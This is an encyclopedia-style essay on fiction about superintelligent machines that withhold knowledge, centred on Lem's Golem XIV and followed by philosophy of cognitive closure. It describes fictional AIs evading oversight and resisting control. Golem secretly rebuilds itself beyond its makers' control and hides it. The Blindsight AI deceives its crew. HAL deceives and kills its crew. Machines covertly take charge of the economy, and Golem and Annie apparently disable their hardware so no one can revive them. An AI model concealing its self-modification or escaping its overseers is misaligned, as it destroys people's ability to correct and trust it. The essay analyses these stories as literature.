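# Fictional superintelligent machines that withhold their knowledge from humans

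## What it means for a machine to withhold knowledge

Science fiction has many machines that know far more than the people around them and do not share what they know. Some were built to answer questions, while others run ships, armies or whole economies and have outgrown their makers. The fullest treatment is *Golem XIV* (1981) by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in which a military computer lectures to humans and then stops talking to them. Philosophers and computer scientists also study the problem behind these stories, which is whether a greater mind could know things that no human could follow, and what people should make of its silence.

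An exchange in Watts's *Blindsight*, a 2006 novel about a first meeting with aliens, shows the basic situation. A commander named Sarasti leads a spaceship whose artificial intelligence, the Captain, rarely speaks to the crew. Near the end, Sarasti is dead and the Captain is controlling his body through an optical port in the back of the neck. The speech centres of his brain no longer function, so the Captain uses his fingers to type on a handpad. As it hurries the narrator, Siri Keeton, into an escape shuttle, Keeton asks about Sarasti, "Was it ever him?" The Captain types "GO." Keeton then asks whether the crew ever followed Sarasti's orders or had been following the machine's all along, and the Captain types "U DISLKE ORDRS FRM MCHNES. HAPPIER THS WAY."

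That answer is not a plain yes, but it would make little sense if Sarasti had been acting on his own. So the Captain knew something the crew would very much have liked to know, and it chose not to tell them, though it could have done so in a sentence.

These stories usually concern a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people do, and to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) used a slightly stricter definition, a machine that surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine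 could design better ones. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people usually leave out this condition when they quote him.

Good's condition can fail either because the machine is unwilling to tell or because it is unable to. A machine withholds knowledge when it has the knowledge, could convey at least part of it, and chooses not to. Knowledge is incommunicable when its holder cannot convey it to a given listener, however willing the holder is. For example, a mathematician may need only ten minutes to explain a proof to a colleague but never be able to explain it to a six-year-old.

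A system as a whole is opaque when outsiders cannot understand its workings or reasons, whether or not anyone intends this. The two defence computers in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) are opaque because they communicate in a language their makers cannot read, but this alone does not show that they are hiding something.

### The conditions

Spelled out, a machine withholds knowledge from a listener when it

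1. knows something,
2. knows that it knows it,
3. could convey some of it to that listener, and
4. chooses not to.

In this report, a machine "knows" something if it has the right answer and can use it, whether or not it is conscious. It "chooses" to withhold the answer if only its own aims and judgement stop it from telling humans, so it would tell them if it wanted to.

A machine that fails the first condition is ignorant. Ignorance can be hard to tell from withholding, because a machine with a secret may also claim not to know.

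The second condition, which is easier to overlook, is that the machine must be aware of what it knows. Cyclists turning right first steer slightly to the left, but most would sincerely deny it because they have the skill without knowing what it consists of. A machine in that state is not withholding anything. Its knowledge is hidden because the machine is opaque, and someone would have to extract it.

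If the third condition fails, the knowledge is incommunicable. The words "some of it" matter because a machine might be unable to convey nine-tenths of what it knows and still withhold the remaining tenth. Its inability would then excuse its silence about the larger part, but not about the smaller.

The fourth condition can fail for different reasons. The machine may tell all it can. It may want to speak but have a built-in rule that stops it, in which case someone else is withholding through the machine. Or the subject may never have come up, and then silence is not withholding unless the machine can see that the listener would want to know, as the Captain surely could.

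A question that rests on a false assumption, or that nobody has properly stated, has no answer. Even a machine that knew everything and wished to help could not answer it, so its failure to answer is not withholding. A willing machine will explain what is wrong with the question if it can. A machine that could explain the problem but deliberately leaves the questioner confused is withholding knowledge.

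### Three machines that do not withhold

Several of the best-known frustrating computers in fiction do not meet the definition. In Asimov's 1956 story *The Last Question*, people put the same question to a series of increasingly powerful computers over ten trillion years. Two half-drunk technicians ask it first, in 2061, over a five-dollar bet. They want to know whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe that will eventually put out every star. Multivac, the giant computer they look after, falls silent and then prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER." People ask Multivac's successors five more times and get the same reply.

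The machines in Asimov's "The Last Question" are unable, rather than unwilling, to say how entropy can be reversed. One of the later machines explains that it has been collecting data for a hundred billion years, that the data are still insufficient, and that it will keep working. By the time the last human mind has fused with the last computer, the machine has gathered all the data there are, but it learns how to reverse entropy only after working out how they fit together. Nobody is left to tell by then, so it answers by carrying out the reversal, and there is light.

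The first condition is tested just before the discovery, when the machine has every fact from which the answer follows but does not yet have the answer. If that counted as knowledge, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would also know every theorem that follows from them, so the machine is better described as ignorant of the answer.

Asimov's computers are also opaque throughout, but they are frank. Even in 2061, no single person has a firm grasp of Multivac, and the later machines design their own successors. The only character who withholds knowledge, and who meets all four conditions, is a human named Jerrodd, a father moving his family to a new planet. He asks the ship's computer the question because his small daughters are crying about the stars going out. He reads the usual reply, tells the girls that the computer will take care of everything when the time comes, and destroys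 the printout.

Deep Thought has a different problem, since it does have an answer. In *The Answer to Life, The Universe, and Everything*, a passage from the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (Adams, 1979), a race of hyperintelligent beings builds a computer and asks it for the answer to life, the universe and everything. Seven and a half million years later, it announces that the answer is forty-two. Adams makes the machine almost too forthcoming. It warns its audience twice that they will not like the answer, but gives it when they insist. It has checked the result thoroughly, and suggests the problem is that they have never known what the question is.

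LitCharts' study guide to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* observes that the beings had made a demand rather than asked a question. When they ask Deep Thought for the question, it cannot supply it, but offers to design a greater computer, the Earth, that will find it in ten million years. Deep Thought is therefore open about the answer and admits that it does not know the question.

A more ambitious reading comes from Brochhausen's *Don’t Panic! It’s the Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, which compares the scene with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that if an answer cannot be put into words, neither can the question. On this view, more careful phrasing would not have helped the beings, because ultimate meaning lies outside language and no speaker could communicate it to any listener. The plot only partly fits this reading, since Deep Thought treats the question as something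 a bigger computer can calculate, and presumably print. Brochhausen would reply that the new computer's program is life on Earth itself, and that Wittgenstein allowed that such truths could show themselves in living. On either reading, Deep Thought is not withholding knowledge from the beings.

Sheckley (1953), in *Ask a Foolish Question*, imagines a machine that is harder to classify. A vanished race built Answerer to help less sophisticated peoples. It knows everything and is eager to tell, but it can answer only valid questions. One creature asks about "purple", the substance its kind gathers. Eighteen beings ask why a nineteenth appears whenever eighteen of them meet. Two men, a physicist named Morran and a dying biologist named Lingman, ask whether the universe is expanding and what life is. Each question assumes a mistaken picture of the world, so Answerer can answer none of them. Lingman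 realizes that if someone asked him why he was born under Scorpio, he could not reply in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac has nothing to do with it.

Lingman could, however, explain what is wrong with astrology. Answerer has no such freedom. When Morran invites it to reply in its own terms, it says that it can only answer questions. Privately, it regrets that its builders did not let it try to unravel muddled questions. Answerer is aware of what it knows but did not choose to stay silent. If anyone is withholding knowledge here, it is the builders, who seem to have done so by oversight.

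It is less clear whether Answerer *could* convey what it knows, and Sheckley's story offers support for both views. It ends by calling the true questions ones that no one can understand, which suggests that lifting the rule would change nothing. Yet the two men do learn from the machine that their basic assumptions are wrong. Morran's own comparison also counts against his despair, because it shows that a very wide gap in knowledge does not by itself make the knowledge impossible to convey. He likens the pair of them to a hunter without any science who asks a physicist why his arrow cannot reach the sun. Lingman says that the physicist would not even attempt an answer, but the physicist could give a true, partial one by explaining that the sun is much farther away than it looks and that arrows fall back to the ground.

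### Reasons for silence

The machines in fiction that do keep quiet have five main reasons for it:

- The hearer could not grasp it, as Golem XIV tells its human audience about most of what it thinks.
- It is not worth saying to people. Gibson (1984), in *Neuromancer*, ends with a newly merged intelligence that says "I talk to my own kind" and soon blanks the screen.
- It would harm the hearer, which is why the Machines that run the world economy in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) do not tell people how far they have taken charge.
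- It would harm the machine's plans, as when the Captain in *Blindsight* needs a crew that will follow orders.
- Someone has forbidden it, as with the robot in Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), whose master ordered it to give out no information.

A machine withholds knowledge in the full sense if it could explain at least some of what it knows but stays silent, whether to spare the hearer, to protect a plan or from lack of interest. If the hearer could not understand any of it, the knowledge is incommunicable.

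A machine that has been forbidden to share what it knows may or may not count as withholding it. Clarke's robot cannot lift the block on its own speech. Another computer has to trick it by staging the return of the "Great Ones" its master had preached about, so its long-dead master is really the one withholding the knowledge. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and by Wilks's account the most famous machine of its kind in science fiction, is a more doubtful case. It has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake, and Clarke's novel blames its breakdown on the conflict between those orders and its general duty to report accurately. But HAL goes on to kill its crew, which nobody ordered, so it is hard to argue that it only follows orders. HAL also chats and plays chess with the men it is deceiving, which shows that a machine can withhold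 knowledge without being silent.

The reasons for withholding knowledge also overlap, and the reason a machine gives may not be its real one. The Captain says that its crew were happier not knowing, but not knowing also made them easier to command. Gibson's machine gives no reason, and indifference is only the most natural guess.

Most of these stories make two assumptions, and each needs its own argument. The first is that a machine could know things no human could understand, even with unlimited time, help and explanation. The second is that the machine would withhold its knowledge, even the part it could explain.

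## Lem's Golem XIV and the machine that stops answering

*Golem XIV* argues for both assumptions, mostly through the machine itself. Stanisław Lem published the first part, which ends with the machine's first lecture, in Polish in 1973, in a collection of introductions to nonexistent books. The full book, which added a second lecture and an afterword, followed in 1981. Marc E. Heine's English translation appeared in 1985.

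Lem presents the story, which appears in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, as a scholarly edition from a university press in 2047. It has a foreword from 2027 by Irving Creve, an MIT researcher who worked with Golem for years and grew attached to it. Thomas Fuller, a retired general who speaks for the people who paid for the machine, replies in a short, irritable introduction. The edition then gives a page of instructions for first-time visitors and two lectures, one about humankind and the other, the forty-third in the series, about Golem itself. Creve's friend Richard Popp writes the afterword, dated July 2047. By then Creve is dead and Golem has been silent for many years.

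None of these people is neutral. Creve is grateful to Golem, Fuller resents it, and Popp felt "cheated and betrayed" when it stopped talking. Apart from the lectures and a few remarks the others quote, everything readers learn about the silence comes from them.

### How a war computer became a philosopher

In Creve's foreword, the United States follows the nuclear and missile races with a third race, in strategic thinking. In 1986 it sets up a board with a first-year budget of $19 billion to develop a machine that can plan military, political and economic strategy all at once. Soon after 2000 the engineers stop designing each generation of computers themselves. They let new ones evolve inside a national computer network at night, when few people are using it, and get through 65 generations in about ten years.

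The name Golem stands for "General Operator, Long-Range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling". To stabilize the machines ethically, the builders made obedience to the president and loyalty to the national interest part of their structure, instead of teaching them morality as people teach it to children. These were meant to work like a bodily urge, which a person can resent but cannot switch off. Officials ridiculed a professor named Eldon Patch for warning that a clever enough machine might still question all its values and find a way around any order it could not refuse directly.

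Events soon proved him right. In 2023 Golem XII, which was serving as chief of the general staff, assessed the intelligence of the general it was supposed to work with and then refused to work with him. Its owners dismantled it. Golem XIV, its replacement, told a meeting of experts that it had no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it did not change its mind when they threatened to dismantle it too. Another machine, Supermaster, informed a congressional hearing that geopolitics was trivial beside ontology, the study of what exists, and a general tried to attack it. Creve concludes that the country had spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers". (They are luminal because they compute with light.)

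The Pentagon's last hope was a machine of a new design, code-named Honest Annie, that was more powerful than any Golem. "Annie" was short for "annihilator". For nine months Annie received the usual education in facts and values. Then it cut itself off from the outside world and stopped responding to questions or anything else. The authorities suspected its builders of sabotage. After a public scandal and a two-year inquiry, the Pentagon permanently lent Golem XIV and Annie to MIT.

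Two machines in the book go silent. Annie stops before it has told people anything, while Golem talks for six years first. Golem calls Annie its cousin and communicates with it in some way, though never in a human language. Nearly everything people know about Annie's mind therefore comes from Golem, which says it finds its cousin hard to understand.

### What Golem keeps back

Golem talks a great deal during its years at MIT. Creve estimates that a complete edition of its conversations would fill about 6,700 pages. He thinks most of them are unsuitable for the public, either because they require specialist training or because nobody alive could follow them. Golem also withholds some things, for different reasons.

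Before each session the moderator gives Golem a list of proposed guests. Golem admits some only if they say nothing. The researchers at first suspect a bias against people from the humanities, then give up guessing because Golem refuses to name its criteria. It could probably tell them something useful. Twenty years later, Popp recalls that in private Golem would look up a candidate's publications, judge the person's intellect within seconds and give a blunt opinion.

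Golem also ignores questions, changes the agreed subject or ends a session without explanation. This is partly because, according to the instructions for visitors, it either ignores illogical remarks or points out the mistake. The instructions don't explain why it breaks off sessions. Golem can also model a person's mind and predict well in advance what they will say. This ability unnerves visitors, but Golem seldom uses it in front of them, and Creve does not know whether it holds back out of consideration.

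Golem also holds back in a way that is harder to notice. In the early days its talk would suddenly become too difficult for anyone to follow, which the staff called its "disappearance" or "escape". Later it learned to stay within its listeners' reach. Creve compares it to a trained elephant that has to be careful not to hurt people while it plays with them, and admits that he finds this insulting. If Creve is right about the reason, what Golem leaves out on these occasions cannot be communicated to its listeners. But they have no way to check whether it is omitting what they could not grasp or what it would rather they did not know.

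General Fuller describes the plainest case of withholding, which Creve's foreword does not mention. While Golem was still under military control, it gradually rebuilt itself until its makers could no longer control it, and it told nobody. When a congressional committee asked about this, Golem replied that "Daedalus too declined to inform Minos of certain properties of feather and wax". In the Greek myth, the craftsman Daedalus escapes from King Minos of Crete on wings he has made from feathers and wax.

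Golem knew that it was changing and could have said so in a sentence, but it deliberately withheld the fact because reporting it would have ended its escape. Fuller calls this bad behaviour towards its "parents", but fairly reports Creve's view that trying to make such a mind a slave of the Pentagon was much worse than the trick it used to get free.

In the last lecture, Golem reveals what it calls a state secret, which is that Annie needs no electricity supply because it can release nuclear energy by thinking in certain ways, and could do the same at a great distance. Golem says it can share this with an easy mind because its listeners will not be able to do anything with the information. It had kept quiet about its own transformation earlier, when they could have acted on the news.

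### Zones of silence

The same lecture introduces "zones of silence", the book's most relevant idea for this subject. Golem uses the term primarily for something that happens to a mind as it grows, although the name suggests a failure of communication.

Golem asks the audience to put the human brain at zero on a scale, with animals' brains below zero, and to imagine inflating the brain like a balloon. As the brain expands, its IQ rises to 200, then 300, then 400. At some point the balloon vanishes into a layer of cloud, which represents a zone of silence. If it comes out at the top, it is a stronger mind than before, with another such layer above it.

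A mind inside a zone is paralysed because it has grown too much to keep working in the old way but cannot yet work in the new one. Lem has Golem argue that natural evolution can never get a species through a zone, because evolution moves by small steps and a paralysed creature would not survive them. Humans have therefore stopped below the first zone. To cross a zone, a mind must be thoroughly rebuilt with outside help.

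Golem got round this by dividing itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other. It also set up a rescue routine to revive it if the attempt failed. It worked out only afterwards that the routine would have been useless, because some of the changes are irreversible, and it admits that it had more luck than sense. A mind entering a zone cannot find out beforehand whether it is in a tunnel or a trap, and Golem says it can prove that no general theory could settle this for every mind. Golem XIII seems to have been trapped. The factory had rejected it for a "schizophrenic defect", but according to Golem XIV it had bored deep into the zone, risen higher than its successor and got stuck.

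Golem compares this to the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Similarly, Golem argues, evolution cannot reach some kinds of mind step by step. This is only an analogy, because Gödel's theorem is about formal systems and does not imply that growing brains must stall at intervals. Golem admits that it does not know why the obstacles come in layers.

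Communication is difficult because minds on either side of a zone work so differently that little can pass between them. Golem's audience understands a little of what it says, since it is only one zone above them, but people hear nothing from Annie, which is one zone above Golem. Golem thinks it has about as much trouble communicating with Annie as people have with Golem.

A better interpreter might solve the problem if the zones only interfered with communication, but if they are barriers to growth, the listener would have to become another kind of mind. Golem draws this conclusion in its first lecture, where it describes three choices facing humanity. People can accept the products of a higher intelligence without understanding them, and remain children who never grow up. They can rebuild their own minds and stop being human in any sense they would now recognize, or they can stay where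 they are and stagnate. Golem thinks people who stay below the barrier may go on learning forever, but only in a human way. This limit is close to what philosophers call cognitive closure.

### The argument for silence

Golem never sets out its case for silence in steps. The pieces are scattered over the two lectures and Popp's afterword, but they fit together like this:

1. Minds at different levels differ in kind, and not only in speed or in how much they know.
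2. A higher mind can hold a lower mind's picture of the world, but the lower mind cannot hold the higher one's.
3. The higher mind therefore has to speak in terms of the lower mind's picture, and translation into that picture destroys what matters.
4. Passing the knowledge on untranslated is no better, because knowledge that learners cannot join to what they already know is worthless to them.
5. A higher mind that understands this will be inclined to silence.

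Golem uses chimpanzees to explain how it differs in kind from humans. People have taught some chimpanzees sign language, and a man can present himself to one as a keeper, a runner, a father or a juggler, but not as a priest or a mathematician. The chimpanzee could watch a hermit living on top of a pillar, but nobody could explain to it why he chose to live there. Golem adds that human geniuses do not help to bridge such gaps. It compares a genius to a card player who is dealt a complete suit, which is very rare but comes from the same pack as every other hand. Golem says that it is not a genius and that it belongs to another species.

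The example makes it easy to believe that there is one such gap, between chimpanzees and people. The disputed claim is that there is another above people, and the audience has only Golem's word for it. Golem admits at the end of the first lecture that it has made assertions without supporting them, because it could not fit its proofs into human language.

Golem defends the one-sidedness of the second premise with the image of a traveller on a globe. The traveller can go round for ever without reaching an edge, and only someone looking from outside can see that the surface is finite. In the same way, only a higher mind can see where a lower one's thinking stops. Golem claims to see the limits of human thought, and says that a still higher mind would see the limits of Golem's.

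This premise also gives the higher mind a way to communicate, which Golem describes as talking *through* the lower mind's picture of the world. Golem then does this by describing the universe as a fire that gravity both lights and puts out. If the premise is true, Annie should be able to talk to people the same way. It might not be able to explain its deepest thoughts, but it could presumably say whether it meant to leave people alone, so part of its silence would be a choice.

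Golem cites its own lectures as evidence of what translation destroys. It compares lecturing to giving birth to a leviathan through the eye of a needle, which is possible if the leviathan is small enough, but by then it looks like a flea. "In descending I lose along the way what I wanted to convey," it tells the audience. Golem also knows the problem as a listener, because it has waited in vain for enlightenment from above and learns no more from Annie's statements than it could have guessed.

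The loss need not be total, however. A physicist could still have told Sheckley's hunter part of the truth about his arrow. Golem says only that when the gap is very large, the stronger mind can no longer tell the weaker one anything about the matters most important to the *speaker*. This limit does not cover a great deal that might be important to the listener.

Lem has Popp attribute the premise about worthless knowledge to a lecture on cognition that the book does not include. According to Popp, Golem said that learners who receive knowledge too early will see only that it disagrees with what they believe. Popp gives the example of alchemists, who would have built neither bombs nor reactors if they had been given quantum mechanics. He adds that solid-state physics would have been no use to the medieval Angevin dynasty or the Ottoman court.

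The example of the alchemists and quantum mechanics illustrates how knowledge can arrive too soon, but it gives little reason to think that some knowledge can never arrive. The alchemists' successors did learn quantum mechanics, with the same kind of brain, after a few centuries of intermediate steps. A patient teacher might have shortened the process by supplying those steps in order. To rule this out for humans and Golem, the argument must rely on the difference in kind between them, so the alchemists add little to the case for permanent silence. They help explain, though, why a machine might see no point in handing over its results all at once. Golem allows an exception even to this, since it expects higher minds to give people the "fruits" of knowledge that will not fit into their heads.

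Golem says only that awareness of the loss *inclines* the stronger mind to silence, and other reasons can outweigh an inclination. The argument supports complete silence only if we also assume that nothing short of the essential is worth saying.

Golem lectures to humans and takes some trouble to be understood. It thinks more than a million times faster than a person, so it slows down its speech. It imitates emotions it does not have because they make its meaning clearer, and it fills its talks with fables that it says it does not need itself. When asked to speak about humanity, it picks the three points of view that are most important for its audience.

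It is less clear why Golem lectures at all. In the last lecture it says that it thought of breaking off in the middle of a word, which would have been simplest. It refrained "in consideration of the style which has linked us", not out of politeness or any duty to share the truth. That phrase could mean almost anything. More helpfully, Golem says that people can understand it a little because it has paused on its way up, and that it could have gone on. On this account, the six years of lectures were possible only because Golem had put off a further ascent that would have left it unable to give them.

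That eases the tension, but it also limits what the five premises can explain. They were as true on the first day at MIT as on the last, so they can explain what Golem leaves out of its lectures but not why it stops on the night it does.

### The night Golem stops

Creve had planned a book in three parts, on what Golem said about humans, about itself and about the world. For the third part, he gave Golem a list of yes-or-no questions. He may have hoped to avoid the problem of translation, since a one-word answer has little meaning to lose. Golem never answered the questions, and the third part does not exist.

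Popp thinks Golem did respond, in its way, though Creve had hoped for something less dismissive. In the last lecture, Golem remarks that people have often put yes-or-no questions to the world by experiment, and that the world has given incomprehensible answers. Golem seems to be suggesting that Creve's questions, like those put to Sheckley's Answerer, rested on assumptions that made both yes and no wrong. Popp does not print the questions, so nobody can judge whether they did.

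A few hours after that lecture, at ten past two in the morning, electricity use jumped in both machines' buildings. For nine minutes Golem drew 90 per cent of its grid allowance, while Annie drew 40 per cent more than usual. One researcher calculated that the two had used the same amount, given that Annie normally generated its own power. Then consumption fell to zero. Golem was silent the next day and never spoke again.

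It took a month to get permission to examine the machines. The specialists found worn contacts and faint traces of radioactivity in some of the components. Most of them decided the machines had caused the damage on purpose, as a kind of cover-up. On this theory, Golem and Annie had not needed the extra power for whatever they did that night, and had used it only to make sure nobody could repair or revive them.

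Lem lets Popp report a whole range of explanations:

- Golem and Annie have left on some invisible journey into the cosmos.
- They tried to climb to the next level and came to a bad end.
- Golem killed itself, which was the newspapers' theory.
- Golem was already breaking down, and the last lecture was a symptom. Television commentators liked this one, because it let them dismiss what the lecture said.
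- The silence is a trick. A terrorist group that was planning to destroy both machines believed this for months. Its leader thought that Golem had faked its death so that the plotters would telephone one another and give themselves away.

Members of the public also reported strange lights over the building and visits from Golem in their dreams. Popp says there were no such lights and that the meter readings were the only clue.

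He leaves open whether Golem went on the journey or met the bad end, but he is sure that it did not commit suicide. He points out that Golem controlled the temperature and air in its own sealed chamber and could have put an end to all that if it had wanted to. Although he is the main witness to Golem's silence, he also withholds things himself. He declines to give his other arguments against suicide, calling them irrelevant, and mentions elsewhere that he has opinions about the departure that he has never made public. He also says that he and Creve could have cleared up a misunderstanding about the last lecture but kept quiet because Creve preferred it.

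Popp reads the lecture as a farewell. Golem had mentioned its "approaching departure" near the beginning, though it also told the audience not to expect a dramatic exit. It had also said that Annie seemed to be preparing for a further journey. There were physical reasons to leave, since by Golem's figures a brain twelve zones up would need an ocean to cool it, and one eighteen zones up would melt the continents. Popp believes people's hostility also played some part, but that the decision was already made. He also thinks Golem described Annie's powers to reassure its listeners that those powers would not be used against them.

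Popp admits that his evidence is circumstantial. His opinion has also changed greatly since the foreword, where Creve quotes him as saying that Golem takes no interest in people because it can learn nothing essential from them. Popp now argues that Golem takes care to reassure people, and says that he and Creve found a "secret consolation" in understanding the lecture.

If Popp is right about the farewell, Golem did not hide that it was leaving, only when and how, which it could surely have put into words. After that night it may not be withholding anything, because withholding requires someone who still has the knowledge. The hardware would be equally cold whether Golem had gone elsewhere, no longer existed, or was refusing to speak.

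Golem itself had warned against dividing silence into simple categories. Discussing why no signals arrive from other minds in the universe, it says there is no reason to suppose that the minds able to speak are unwilling and the willing ones are unable. The puzzle may not divide that way, or in any other way people would think of.

### A paradox only for humans

Golem also appears earlier in the same volume, in a sales brochure for Vestrand's Extelopedia, an encyclopedia of the future. The publisher's computers predict the events, and even the languages, that the entries describe. One sample page has an entry on paradoxes of prediction, the last of which is the Golem paradox.

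The entry begins with a joke about Herostratus, who burned down the temple at Ephesus to become famous. It says his real name was Heterostratus, because he destroyed something other than himself, whereas an Autostratus destroys himself. This is the only part of the paradox anyone has translated. The rest is a line of meaningless syllables and symbols that, according to the entry, cannot be translated into any human language or any mathematical or logical notation.

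The entry singles out one of several hundred interpretations of the Golem paradox, by the great mathematician T. Vroedel, who holds that it is a paradox for humans but not for Golem. It is supposed to be the first paradox whose status depends on the intelligence of whoever is thinking about it. Vroedel reappears later, in Creve's foreword, as a 22-year-old doctoral student. Golem met Vroedel briefly and said, "You will become a computer," which Creve explains was a compliment.

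Many paradoxes are like this in one sense. A paradox is an argument that seems sound but leads to a conclusion that seems impossible, and it stops being a paradox for anyone who finds the mistake. Zeno's argument that a runner can never finish a race troubles students less once they learn how an infinite series of distances can add up to a finite one. A teacher can explain this to them, but Golem cannot pass on whatever resolves its paradox, and humans cannot even state the problem properly.

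The joke therefore has the same structure as the argument for silence, and the same weakness. To humans, a paradox that only a superior mind can resolve looks just like a line of gibberish that people respect. Vroedel's theory would fit either. The translated fragment may hint at the ending, since Golem's last lecture describes minds that grow until they collapse under their own gravity, and most of the experts thought that Golem had wrecked its own components. Lem does not say so, and several hundred interpretations are already in print, so this one deserves no special weight.

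### What critics make of the silence

Lem's official website, Lem.pl, calls Golem's departure from the human world "inexplicable", but "unexplained" would be safer. Popp has an explanation, though he cannot prove it. Golem also gives some reasons for leaving, although the site makes clear that Lem did not share all of the machine's opinions.

The best guide to Golem's silence is Jarzębski's *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (1977), which he wrote before the second lecture and the ending had appeared. Jarzębski argues that Lem's serious fiction from 1959 onwards presents people with things they cannot understand and leaves them unexplained. In the detective novel *The Investigation*, corpses go missing from English graveyards. A statistician can predict where it will happen next, but nobody finds out why. In *Solaris*, scientists try for years to make contact with a living ocean that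 covers a planet. It reads their minds and sends them copies of people they feel guilty about, but they never learn what it wants.

Jarzębski thinks people in these books go wrong because they look for an intention behind everything, and for one that makes sense in human terms. The theories about Golem's silence fit this description well, since suicide, a trick and a cover-up are all things a human might do.

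Unlike the ocean in *Solaris*, Golem can talk. The ocean shares no language with the scientists, so the failure of contact is not surprising. Golem speaks to its audience fluently and at length, makes jokes, and tells them why contact must fail. Yet they learn little more about what it wants than the crew on Solaris learns about the ocean, so the lack of a shared language cannot be the only obstacle.

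Jarzębski also complains that Lem's first novels are didactic. He says the young Lem treated writing as a pulpit and made the reader sit through lessons along with an inexperienced hero. Golem also calls itself a preacher, and tells a listener not to interrupt. But it keeps saying that the main part of its sermon is beyond its listeners' understanding, and neither they nor the reader gets to hear that part.

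## Whether some knowledge is beyond human understanding

Golem's case for silence begins with two claims that Golem does not prove: that minds at different levels differ in kind, and that only the higher mind can hold the other's picture of the world. Some philosophers have defended something close to the first claim on other grounds, starting from the fact that the human brain evolved. They believe in cognitive closure, a mind's permanent inability, because of its structure, to grasp certain concepts or truths.

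Their opponents hold the universality thesis, the view that any mind capable of general reasoning can understand whatever any other mind can, given time and aids. If they are right, Golem could in principle have taught people everything it knew, though perhaps not in one lifetime.

### The argument from evolution

The argument for closure usually runs like this:

1. Every evolved mind has limits that come from its structure.
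2. A chimpanzee, for instance, cannot learn calculus, however patient its teacher.
3. Human minds evolved too.
4. So there are truths that no human can grasp.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) called this condition epistemic boundedness, meaning that "endogenously determined constraints", which come from inside the mind, limit the problems people can solve and therefore what they can know. As Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) explain in *The end of science?*, a critical study of these views, Fodor thought that any finite thinking system has its own structure, which fixes the kinds of thought it can process. This argument does not depend on evolution. He dismissed the idea of a mind without such limits as incoherent.

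The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks that people do science with a particular set of mental capacities, the "science forming faculty", and that anyone who accepts modern biology must accept that this faculty has limits. He divides open questions into problems, which people have not solved but could, and mysteries, which they will never solve. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that there is reason to expect mysteries, because a brain able to understand the whole universe would have used a lot of resources, and our ancestors could spread their genes without one.

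Colin McGinn, the philosopher who coined the term "cognitive closure", goes further and names some of the mysteries, including free will, the self, and how a brain gives rise to consciousness. He believes these questions have ordinary scientific answers and are no harder in themselves than questions science has already settled. But human minds understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, and McGinn thinks consciousness cannot be understood that way.

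The argument is weakest where it infers from the brain's limits that some truths are closed to humans. The brain is slow, forgetful and mortal, but these limits might only delay it. A defender can reply that a capacity can be boundless and still leave things out, just as the even numbers go on forever without including seven. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, credits Descartes with recognizing that the ordinary use of language is "innovative without bounds". On the defender's view, people could keep having new thoughts forever and still be unable to have some thoughts.

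Even so, Fodor's argument doesn't establish Golem's second premise, which requires a hierarchy of minds where higher minds can understand everything lower ones can, and more. The argument shows at most that different kinds of mind have different limits. A machine might understand things that humans cannot and fail to understand things that humans find easy. Some truths might also be beyond every mind, including Golem's.

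Much of the argument's appeal comes from the chimpanzee, a real example of a mind that cannot learn calculus although its close relatives, humans, can. But humans can state McGinn's question about consciousness, gather evidence on it and see why some answers fail, while a chimpanzee cannot even wonder what calculus is about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Boudry and colleagues quote, warns that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question may set off the inquiry that answers it.

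This reply works only for questions that people can ask. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that if there are questions no human could frame, nobody would notice they were missing. The chimpanzee example is therefore poor evidence that consciousness is a permanent mystery, but it makes it easier to believe that some truths might never occur to anyone.

### Having a theory without grasping it

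In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) find three conditions in McGinn's work for a permanent gap in human knowledge to count as closure. The obstacle must lie in the mind rather than in the world, it must hold in principle, and it must block the true theory completely. Humans' inability to observe from Earth what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe is not closure, because any other creature in the same place would be unable to observe it too.

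In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (2026), the science journalist John Horgan doubts that anyone will ever solve his favourite mystery, why there is something rather than nothing. He imagines a godlike computer at the end of time going mad over the question, an idea that came to him during a drug trip in 1981. If he is right, Golem doesn't know the answer either and has none to withhold.

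Vlerick and Boudry mainly object that McGinn confuses two ways of failing to understand. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Mathematicians can count the edges and corners of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, and work out its symmetries, though probably none of them can picture one. Physicists cannot picture curved space-time the way they picture a falling apple, yet satellite navigation depends on their theory of it.

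McGinn claims that people cannot produce the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry argue that his evidence is mostly that the subject is bewildering, which shows at best that people would have trouble grasping such a theory intuitively. Quantum mechanics is bewildering too, and its predictions are extremely accurate. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that this objection weakens McGinn's argument without refuting his conclusion. There may still be something the human mind cannot understand, perhaps even consciousness.

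Suppose Golem dictated a correct theory that its audience could use but never picture. By Vlerick and Boudry's standard, the audience would have access to the truth the theory described, but a listener who had hoped to see *why* it was true might feel that the most important part was still missing.

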